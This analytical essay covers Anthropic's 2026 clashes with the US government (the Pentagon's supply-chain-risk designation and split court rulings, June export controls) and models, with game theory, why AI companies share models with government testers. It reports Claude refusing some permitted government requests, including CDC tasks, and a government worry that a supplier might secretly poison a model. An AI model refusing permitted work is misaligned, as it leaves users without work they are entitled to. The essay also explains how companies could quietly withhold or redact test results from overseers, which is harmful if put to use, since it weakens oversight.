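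For that reason, an administration worried about an AI model has little use for an antitrust suit. It will prefer powers that take effect in days without a judge's prior approval, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June 2026. American companies can challenge such measures afterwards, which Ant could not realistically do, but a court may rule too late to prevent the damage. The Chinese cases may therefore be a better guide than the American ones to how quickly a clash over AI could develop and how much can depend on whether a company's leaders have annoyed the officials in charge.

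## Was growth the cause? Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026

Anthropic had two serious disputes with the US government in the year to September 2026, while its revenue grew about twelvefold. The court records point mainly to causes other than growth. A disagreement over contract terms started the dispute with the Pentagon, and political hostility probably made the punishment much harsher than is usual after a failed negotiation. In the June dispute over export controls, the abilities of two new models probably mattered more.

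### From cleared supplier to supply-chain risk

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found no record that anyone at the Pentagon had identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

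In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

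The clause mattered because the law allows some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. American agencies can buy some kinds of personal data, such as location records from phone apps, that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Pentagon policy restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Amodei argued in emails to the department that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

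On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, kept exchanging drafts politely. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

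Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

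These threats seem to contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is indispensable. An official could hold both views if he thought only the restrictions were dangerous, because either measure would free the military from them. But Michael's formal case for the designation included the risk that Anthropic might tamper with its models, and a company forced to work would have more reason to do that than a willing one.

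Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

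The formal justification came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and said they were "very close here". Anthropic (2026) said in its opening brief to the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

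By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had moved to drop Anthropic's products. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company to express doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's information technology. Congress requires challenges to designations under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

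| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
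| Early decision | Lin suspended the designation on 26 March | The D.C. Circuit left it in force on 8 April |
| Main decision | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

In court, the government defended a much narrower measure than the one Hegseth had announced. It conceded that neither law supported his ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley, lists other concessions about section 3252. Government lawyers accepted that military contractors could use Claude for their other customers, and that a contractor with a general licence could use it to write software for a Pentagon security system unless the department forbade this by some other means.

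### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had worked with the company under the same restrictions for two years. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after newspapers had reported the disagreement, and they acted the day after Amodei publicly refused. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

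She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms openly. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, which the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the department tests each new version before using it.

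The government then said that its real concern was a future version that Anthropic might secretly "poison". Lin took the change of argument as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. The procedure also had problems. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. No one showed Anthropic the assessment in advance, so the company had no chance to correct the mistake about its access to installed models.

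Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and said it was free to choose its AI suppliers. She also rejected the company's claim that Trump's order to the agencies had exceeded his constitutional powers. She objected to penalties that went far beyond ending a contract.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out tasks that government users requested. There had also been a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had good grounds to doubt whether Claude would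 perform as it needed. On this view, a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk through limits it has openly built into its product.

The majority found no First Amendment violation because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to hear from a supplier before excluding it, but lets the agency act immediately if national security is urgently at stake.

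The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same incidents. Government lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation. Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Katsas considered it enough that the episode had left the department uncertain.

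The wording of the laws explains part of the split, since Anthropic is easier to describe as "any person" who might "manipulate" a product than as "an adversary" who might "subvert" one. The D.C. Circuit was also more willing to defer to the military. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

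Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that her colleagues were more worried about the technology. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted.

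That worry could apply to any AI supplier. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what could get them excluded. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern seems reasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed what threats it had in mind.

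Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies, and with military contractors on work that isn't for the Pentagon.

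### The government's best argument

The Pentagon had little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, but it also had an argument that didn't depend on sabotage. A military needs to know that its equipment will work for any mission it can lawfully carry out. If a supplier can rule out some of those missions, a private company gains a say in military decisions that should belong to elected leaders and their appointees. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this case after the April ruling. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying the military needs "full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems.

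There are practical reasons to take this seriously. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. A commander facing an attack by hundreds of drones might not have time to call. The boundary between intelligence work and "mass surveillance" is also hard to define, and an officer who is unsure may hesitate to use the model at all. Suppliers do sometimes refuse requests in wartime. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink satellite coverage for an attack on Russian ships near Crimea.

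Anthropic could answer that its bans partly reflected what its model could not do reliably. A company that believes its model cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian has good reason to forbid its use for autonomous killing. The Pentagon could reply that it tests models itself and should decide how much risk to accept. The ban on surveillance is harder to defend as a technical warning, because Anthropic objected partly that AI would be too effective at it.

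Even if the government's argument is right, it mainly supports buying from another supplier. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used security law instead of winding down the relationship through the ordinary procurement process. Government lawyers replied that ordinary procurement powers would not adequately address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. That concern about subcontractors is serious, but it would not justify telling the Treasury or a housing agency to stop using Claude, let alone forbidding a contractor to use it for unrelated business.

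### The measures of June and after

On 5 June the administration issued a directive on contracts that limit how the government may use what it buys. The directive addressed a type of contract term rather than a single supplier, which suggests that officials objected to such terms and not only to Anthropic.

A week later, on 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so blocking customers abroad would not have been enough. Companies also seldom know their online users' citizenship, which helps explain why Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government had lifted the restriction by 1 July.

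This dispute is harder to interpret than the Pentagon one because it left no comparable court record. The directive named two models and did not restrict the rest of Anthropic's business, as one would expect if officials were mainly worried about what the models could do. But the same administration had spent months in court against the company, and it chose an unusually blunt measure. The quick reversal could mean Anthropic had satisfied a real security concern, or that the pressure had achieved its purpose.

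Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and had a much better relationship with the administration, so the government intervened even without a quarrel. Officials were probably concerned about the abilities of both companies' advanced models.

The government treated the two companies differently, however. It asked OpenAI to delay a launch, while its order to Anthropic took existing products away from customers. Political hostility may explain the difference, but so may timing, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already launched and officials could no longer ask Anthropic to hold them back.

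The FTC has also investigated both companies under consumer protection law. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. This inquiry may be the easiest of the year's measures to connect with growth, since a company with more customers could harm more people. But serious incidents can prompt an investigation of a company of any size, and several had occurred by then.

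### Companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms

Size does not seem to have caused the clash with the Pentagon, because OpenAI and reportedly Google, both larger than Anthropic, reached agreements with it. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion and OpenAI at about $730 billion, while Google's parent company was worth roughly ten times as much as Anthropic. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the military use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted similar terms for classified work before the February deadline.

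Some of these companies still held to the principles that Anthropic was defending. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied those limits largely to existing law and policy. Google's contract reportedly included a statement that its models were not meant for either purpose without proper human oversight, but gave the company no veto over lawful operations. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. The companies that reached agreements accepted wording that left the final decision to the government, which Anthropic refused to do for these two uses.

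Large companies may also have had more to lose by refusing, so growth could be a reason to comply. Google, for example, was defending itself against two federal monopoly cases and sold cloud services across the government.

In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Trump was president, and Google's parent company was worth about twice as much as Anthropic was in February 2026. Military leaders complained publicly about Google, but the government did not call it a security risk or tell contractors to avoid it. So a large technology company could refuse military work under Trump without being blacklisted. However, AI was less important to the military in 2018, and Google was leaving the project rather than asking to stay on its own conditions.

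### How much growth explains

Contract terms best explain how the Pentagon dispute began. The department adopted a rule for all its AI suppliers, Anthropic would not accept it, and the threats followed. Contract terms explain the scale of the punishment much less well, because the Pentagon could have protected itself by moving to another supplier with the help Amodei had offered.

The courts disagreed about how much political hostility mattered. Lin thought that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought that they acted because Anthropic refused to sign. The judges were reviewing different measures, and both motives were probably present. Hostility was probably not the only motive, since the same administration had signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, when the company was already calling for regulation. But officials also attacked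 the company's ideology and tried to cut it off from private customers, which went well beyond what a disagreement over two clauses required.

It is hard to know what would have happened if Anthropic had refused quietly, because no comparable AI company is known to have refused the same terms without publicity. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion about risk. Lin rejected this, partly because private talks were still going well when the public punishment began.

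Model capability seems to matter more for the June restrictions and the staged release of GPT-5.6, but it also brought Anthropic and the government closer. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, even though the Pentagon was still defending the blacklist in court.

Growth is a weak explanation for the dispute itself. Anthropic already had the same two restrictions when it was much smaller, and the Pentagon changed its policy shortly before the dispute. Growth probably did make it easier for Anthropic to refuse. In February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, and the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of that. A small defence start-up that depended on the same contract might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

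The same arithmetic may help explain why the threats were so broad. Cancelling a contract Anthropic could easily do without would have put little pressure on it, while a ban on dealing with military contractors threatened billions of dollars in sales. Nothing in the court record shows that officials reasoned this way. But Anthropic's record share sale in November went ahead while the Pentagon was still excluding Claude, and an official who wants to change the behaviour of a company that can do without the Pentagon's business will be tempted to threaten its sales to other customers.

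## Why companies share voluntarily, and what would make them stop

A company takes a risk each time it voluntarily gives an unreleased model to CAISI or UK AISI. Testers may find a problem that delays the launch, a leak could help a competitor, and officials might later use the results against the company. One reason to share anyway is that the company will have to deal with the same government when its next model is ready. The political scientist John Scholz built a theory of regulation on this idea in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). He used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why firms often comply with trusting inspectors when they could get away with cheating.

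### Sharing as a repeated game

Scholz studied two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost much less. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly. Cooperation was clearly better for both sides, but it was risky because the agency could have accepted the changes and then demanded the scrubber as well, and the firm could have lied about its emissions. The cooperating firm sent formal letters about its progress, but officials would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

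If a firm and an agency dealt with each other only once, each would be safer assuming the worst of the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When they expect to deal with each other again, each risks losing future cooperation by acting against the other.

An AI company and a government play a similar game each time the company develops a model. The company shares what it knows or withholds it. The government may use what it learns with restraint, for example by reporting flaws privately and warning the people who must defend against them, or it may use it against the company by restricting the model or suing. Three payoffs matter to the company:

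- c is what it gets per period while it shares and the government shows restraint.
- d is what it gets in a period when it withholds and the government still trusts it.
- p is what it gets per period in a lasting conflict.

A company gains most in the short run by withholding information from a government that trusts it (d), less by cooperating (c), and least from conflict (p), so d > c > p.

Let w be the weight the company puts on the next period. If w is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. A company that always shares gets c + wc + w²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − w). A company that withholds gets d once and p in every later period, which adds up to d + wp/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good when

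c/(1 − w) ≥ d + wp/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives c ≥ d − wd + wp, which rearranges to

w ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from withholding. The bottom is how much the company's payoff drops once the government stops trusting it. The table gives the threshold for several cases, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured these payoffs for an AI company.

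| Case | c | d | p | Lowest w at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Growth raises the gain from withholding | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Growth softens the punishment | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Government uses shared results to restrict products | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Growth multiplies every payoff by twelve | 36 | 60 | 12 | 0.5 |

A company with a w of 0.7 would share at the starting point but stop in any of the next three cases. In one of those cases, it would stop even if it hadn't grown, because the government had made cooperation less rewarding.

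The last row matters most for the argument about growth, because it shows that the threshold does not move if everything at stake grows in proportion. Growth endangers sharing only when it raises the gain from withholding faster than the loss from a conflict. Anthropic's twelvefold growth raised both. Delays became more expensive, which increased the gain from withholding, but losing the business of military contractors also became more expensive, which increased the loss from a conflict. Growth can also make a company more patient. Scholz expected firms close to bankruptcy to care little about future dealings with a regulator, and a company that expects to be in business for decades has more reason to protect the relationship.

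### How much the future counts

Scholz's w combines how much a firm discounts future money with how likely it thinks another round is. He treated a 20 percent annual cost of capital as a w of 0.8. But AI companies release models more than once a year, and at the same cost of capital, a company with a new model every four months would have a w of about 0.94 if it were sure the arrangement would survive. If it thought the office and its promises had only an 80 percent chance of lasting until the next model, w would fall to about 0.75. So turnover among CAISI's directors may discourage sharing more than anything in the company's finances.

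Slow detection has a similar effect. Scholz modelled uncertainty about a firm's behaviour as longer rounds, because a cheating firm keeps the benefit until the agency finds out. If officials need two releases to notice that a company is withholding information, a w of 0.75 shrinks to 0.56 (0.75 squared). If they need three, it shrinks to 0.42, below even the lowest threshold in the table. Companies therefore have a reason to withhold information if officials can't tell when it is missing.

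The calculation so far assumes that the conflict never ends. Scholz preferred a more forgiving rule called tit for tat, in which the agency cooperates at first and then copies whatever the firm did last. The agency punishes withholding quickly but resumes cooperating once the firm does. A firm might then alternate between withholding in one round and sharing in the next, while the agency punishes it, so w must also be high enough to make alternating unprofitable. Suppose the company gets nothing in the rounds when it shares and the government punishes it. At the starting point in the table, sharing every time then requires a w of at least 0.67, up from 0.5. If the gain from withholding rises to 9, the company would average 4.5 by alternating, against 3 by always sharing, and no amount of patience would make it share every time. A government dealing with such a company would need a punishment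 that lasts longer than one release. A permanent blacklist would be too long, because the company would have nothing to gain by cooperating again.

### The government's side of the bargain

The government needs a reason for restraint too. Let C be its payoff per period from restraint while the company shares, D its payoff from turning shared information against a company that still trusts it, and P its payoff in a lasting conflict. By the same reasoning, it must weight the next period at least (D − C)/(D − P) as much as the current one. In Scholz's pollution example, the agency gets 100 tons of emission cuts from cooperation, 125 from exploiting a cooperative firm and 75 from conflict, so its threshold is also 0.5. Sharing lasts only if both sides meet their thresholds, so an impatient government can end it even if the company is patient. An official who expects to leave office before the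 next model is ready has little personal reason to protect a successor's access.

Gradual pressure can also erode a company's goodwill. Scholz describes an agency that has $100 to spend on supervising each firm but needs only $80 for a firm that cooperates. As more firms cooperate, the agency spends the savings on closer supervision, until the cooperative firms face the full scrutiny they had hoped to avoid. AI testers could erode goodwill in a similar way, without meaning any harm, by treating whatever a company agrees to share as the minimum for next time.

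Small changes in the terms can move the threshold a lot. In another of Scholz's hypothetical cases, it is 0.67. Adding $150 to the $9,400 that cooperation costs the firm raises it to 0.92, while letting firms meet the agency's goals 10 percent more cheaply lowers it to 0.23. A testing office might offer the equivalent of that 10 percent by answering quickly, scheduling flexibly or sharing useful intelligence about attackers. Scholz also argued that firms are more likely to mention newly discovered problems to an agency that is likely to help solve them than to one that will respond with a rule.

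### The threat of a law

A company may also share because a legal requirement would be worse for it. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998) describes a firm that can adopt a safety measure voluntarily or wait to see whether the government requires it. Acting voluntarily is usually cheaper, because the firm can choose its own methods and gets credit with the public. So if a law is certain, the firm has little reason to wait. If there is no chance of a law, the firm will act only if higher sales and lower legal damages cover the cost.

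Suppose a law on sharing test results would cost an AI company $100 million a year, while sharing them voluntarily would cost $60 million (both figures are made up). Leaving other benefits aside, the company should share if it thinks the chance of a law is at least 60 percent. If lobbying cuts that chance from 70 percent to 30 percent, the most it would spend on voluntary sharing falls from $70 million to $30 million.

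*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, found that a regulator and a single polluter can always reach a deal that benefits both. How much the polluter cleans up under the deal depends on how likely a law is. Lobbying that removes the threat of a law may therefore leave an agreement in place but require less of the polluter. For AI, this means the number of companies with testing agreements is a poor measure of how much they share.

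A company may even sign an agreement it does not intend to keep. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, notes that almost no voluntary environmental agreements are legally binding, so if a polluter breaks its promise, the regulator can only ask for the law it had threatened. Passing a law takes time, and a polluter may sign just to delay it. In his model, the polluter keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the discounted cost of the future law, including what the polluter would spend on lobbying to weaken that law. If the law and the lobbying would cost $100 million and the company's discount factor is 0.8, it will keep promises that cost up to $80 million.

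Glachant argues in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* that unenforceable agreements can do more good than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. Effective lobbying is likely to weaken the law as well. Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may use such agreements because political opposition has blocked anything stronger. The American arrangements of 2026 fit that explanation fairly well, since the order that created the voluntary framework also disclaimed any licensing requirement.

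It is hard to judge how credible the threat of a federal law is at the end of 2026. The president has promised not to stifle the industry, but control of Congress is about to change, and some of the companies are themselves asking for limits. Threats from the executive branch may have a different effect, because a threat encourages sharing only if companies can avoid it by sharing. After the export controls of June, some companies may come to believe that officials restrict models because of what testers learn about them. The threat of restrictions would then give those companies a reason to share less.

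### When silence counts as bad news

Officials can also put pressure on a company by drawing conclusions from what it leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and that the seller knows the number and cannot lie about it. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does better by stating the true number.

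Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and listed a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator as one application. If an AI company has tested whether a model can help someone make biological weapons and will not give officials the score, the officials should assume that the score is alarming. A company with a mediocre score would then prefer to reveal it, and eventually only the company with the worst score would gain nothing by disclosing it. In theory, the government would learn all the scores without any power to demand them.

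The result depends on three strong assumptions: the company cannot lie, officials can easily check what it says, and they know it has something to disclose. Milgrom noted that he had assumed buyers could detect any withholding, and he left the case where they cannot for later work.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that when outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information, managers with bad news can withhold it and be mistaken for managers who have no information. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the company never ran it. Companies with scores below about 41 will then stay silent, and officials who hear nothing will estimate the score at about 41. If officials put that chance at only 10 percent, the cutoff falls to about 24. An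 official who knows which tests a company has run can therefore learn a good deal from its silence.

Officials can infer less from a company's silence about incidents than from its silence about tests, because they may have no reason to suspect that an incident occurred. Australia's government could not have inferred anything from OpenAI's silence about the intrusion into the Medicare portal, since it did not know there was anything to report.

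Silence also becomes less informative when disclosure itself harms a company. Robert Verrecchia showed this for companies and investors in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If disclosing any test score harms the company as much as losing 20 points, companies with scores up to 40 will say nothing. If the harm equals 30 points, the cutoff rises to 60. Conflict with a government increases this harm, because lawyers must check every document and a court or hostile agency might use it later. Companies with reassuring results then stay silent too, so officials who assume the worst will be wrong more often.

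Officials also have limited time. In a variation of Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only some of the seller's information, and the seller presents the most favourable items. A developer with 200 test results and an hour with a small government team would be tempted to do the same. The buyer in the model assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item he was shown, so he is not fooled, but he cannot tell how much worse it is.

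### Where the model is too simple

The game treats the government as a single player, but a government is made up of many agencies. CAISI can promise restraint only for itself, not for the FTC or the officials who administer export controls. A company deciding what to share has to consider everyone who might see it, and one aggressive agency can reduce the benefit of cooperating with all the others. But a conflict with one department need not lead to the lasting punishment assumed in the game, as the NSA's continued use of Mythos showed.

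An agency may also have goals besides its official one, such as winning political support by being lenient. In Scholz's pollution example, if the agency values that support as much as 26 tons of emissions, it will be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm will cheat every time. Scholz called this the equivalent of capture, though from outside it might look like an unusually friendly relationship.

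Competition can encourage or discourage sharing. One company's disclosure makes its rivals' silence look worse, but if sharing by some companies is enough to prevent a law, the rest can benefit without contributing. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that part of an industry may still have reason to take part even when other firms free-ride. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm most hostile to regulation essentially determines the outcome. CAISI's separate agreements with each company should weaken that firm's influence, but a company that learns of a rival's easier terms will probably ask for the same.

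People inside the companies have their own values. Scholz cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, that about 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, 5 percent will always break rules, and the other 75 percent will obey as long as they believe the government will punish the 5 percent. An AI company may employ people with all three attitudes. Some engineers would warn officials about a dangerous model even if their managers preferred to wait, especially if the law protected them. Others might refuse to help a government they distrust, as many Google employees did over Project Maven. A company that withholds information may lose staff who joined because of its promises about safety, which makes withholding less attractive than it appears from the numbers in the table.

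Scholz's figures were hypothetical, and he left testing his model to later research. The model is more useful for judging which changes make sharing more or less likely than for predicting when a particular company will stop.

### Early signs of a breakdown

A company that expects cooperation with the government to stop benefiting it has reason to share less before that happens. Scholz showed that cooperation can become a losing strategy some time before an expected change for the worse. A wary company is also more likely to share a little less each time than to refuse outright, because it gains from withholding only until officials notice.

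A company might give testers less time with each model before its release, going from 30 days to 15 for the next model and three for the one after. All three would comply with the executive order. Late access limits what testers can find and leaves little time to act on it, which reduces the risk that the release will be delayed. The change could also be innocent, if the company is releasing models faster.

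The company might keep to its schedule but narrow the access it gives. It might stop providing the version with reduced safeguards, leave out the reasoning records, limit the number of questions testers may ask, or exclude evaluators from certain agencies. Excluding those evaluators would suggest that the company fears how other parts of the government will use the results, though it might only be worried about theft.

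Companies may also involve more lawyers. Engineers who used to answer a tester's question the same afternoon may send it to the legal department, and the answer may come back a week later in careful language. Lawyers are normal when the two sides are drafting an agreement, but it is a worse sign when they join routine technical calls, because the company is then preparing for someone to use its words against it.

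Companies may redact more of the reports they give governments, or send summaries in place of results. They have good reason to remove trade secrets, such as training methods. Removing failed tests, dates or the names of affected systems is more worrying, because these details would help officials judge a danger but would be of little use to a competitor.

None of these proves much alone. If all the companies give testers less time, the likely cause is the pace of releases, while a change at only one company suggests a problem in that relationship. So does a loss of access soon after a lawsuit, a leak or a new demand. To make these comparisons, officials need to have recorded from the beginning how many days they had, what they received and how long answers took.

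Companies can watch for similar signs in the government. Government testers may stop returning their findings, officials from enforcement agencies may start attending technical meetings, or a result that a company shared in confidence may turn up in a public complaint. A company that sees this has reason to share less of its next model, and officials may mistake this response to their own conduct for hostility. Officials therefore usually do better to ask about a late or heavily redacted report before punishing the company.

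## What past and present conflicts have done to sharing

After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, American technology companies kept giving the government what the law required but cut back some of the help they were free to refuse. That dispute was about user data, and there are years of figures on it. The record of government access to AI models begins only in 2023, and almost all of that access has been voluntary. Even so, the clearest loss of access came from a government order rather than a company's hostility.

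### User data after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. Some described PRISM, a programme that collected emails, chats and files from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. A 2008 surveillance law compelled the companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, though many readers assumed they had volunteered.

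Yahoo had fought an earlier version of this law in secret. It refused government orders in 2007, arguing that they required searches without a warrant. It lost in the surveillance court in April 2008 and again on appeal that August. Government lawyers had asked the court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day if it kept refusing, with the fine doubling every week. Ten weeks of refusal would have cost about $1.8 billion, a quarter of Yahoo's revenue that year. Yahoo complied, and the public did not learn until 2013 which company had brought the case.

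In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The NSA had collected about 181 million records this way in 30 days, without the companies' agreement. Google had already sped up a plan to encrypt its links that summer, and Yahoo finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014. Encryption made the tapped traffic unreadable but had no effect on PRISM, through which the NSA obtained customer data from companies by legal order, because a company that holds the keys can still decrypt a customer's email when the law requires it.

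Apple went further by giving up some of its ability to help police. When they sent it a locked iPhone and a warrant, it had often been able to copy the photos and messages, and prosecutors later said it had done so about 70 times since 2008. In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, which encrypted most of a phone's data with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple did not know the passcode, so it told police it could no longer extract the data.

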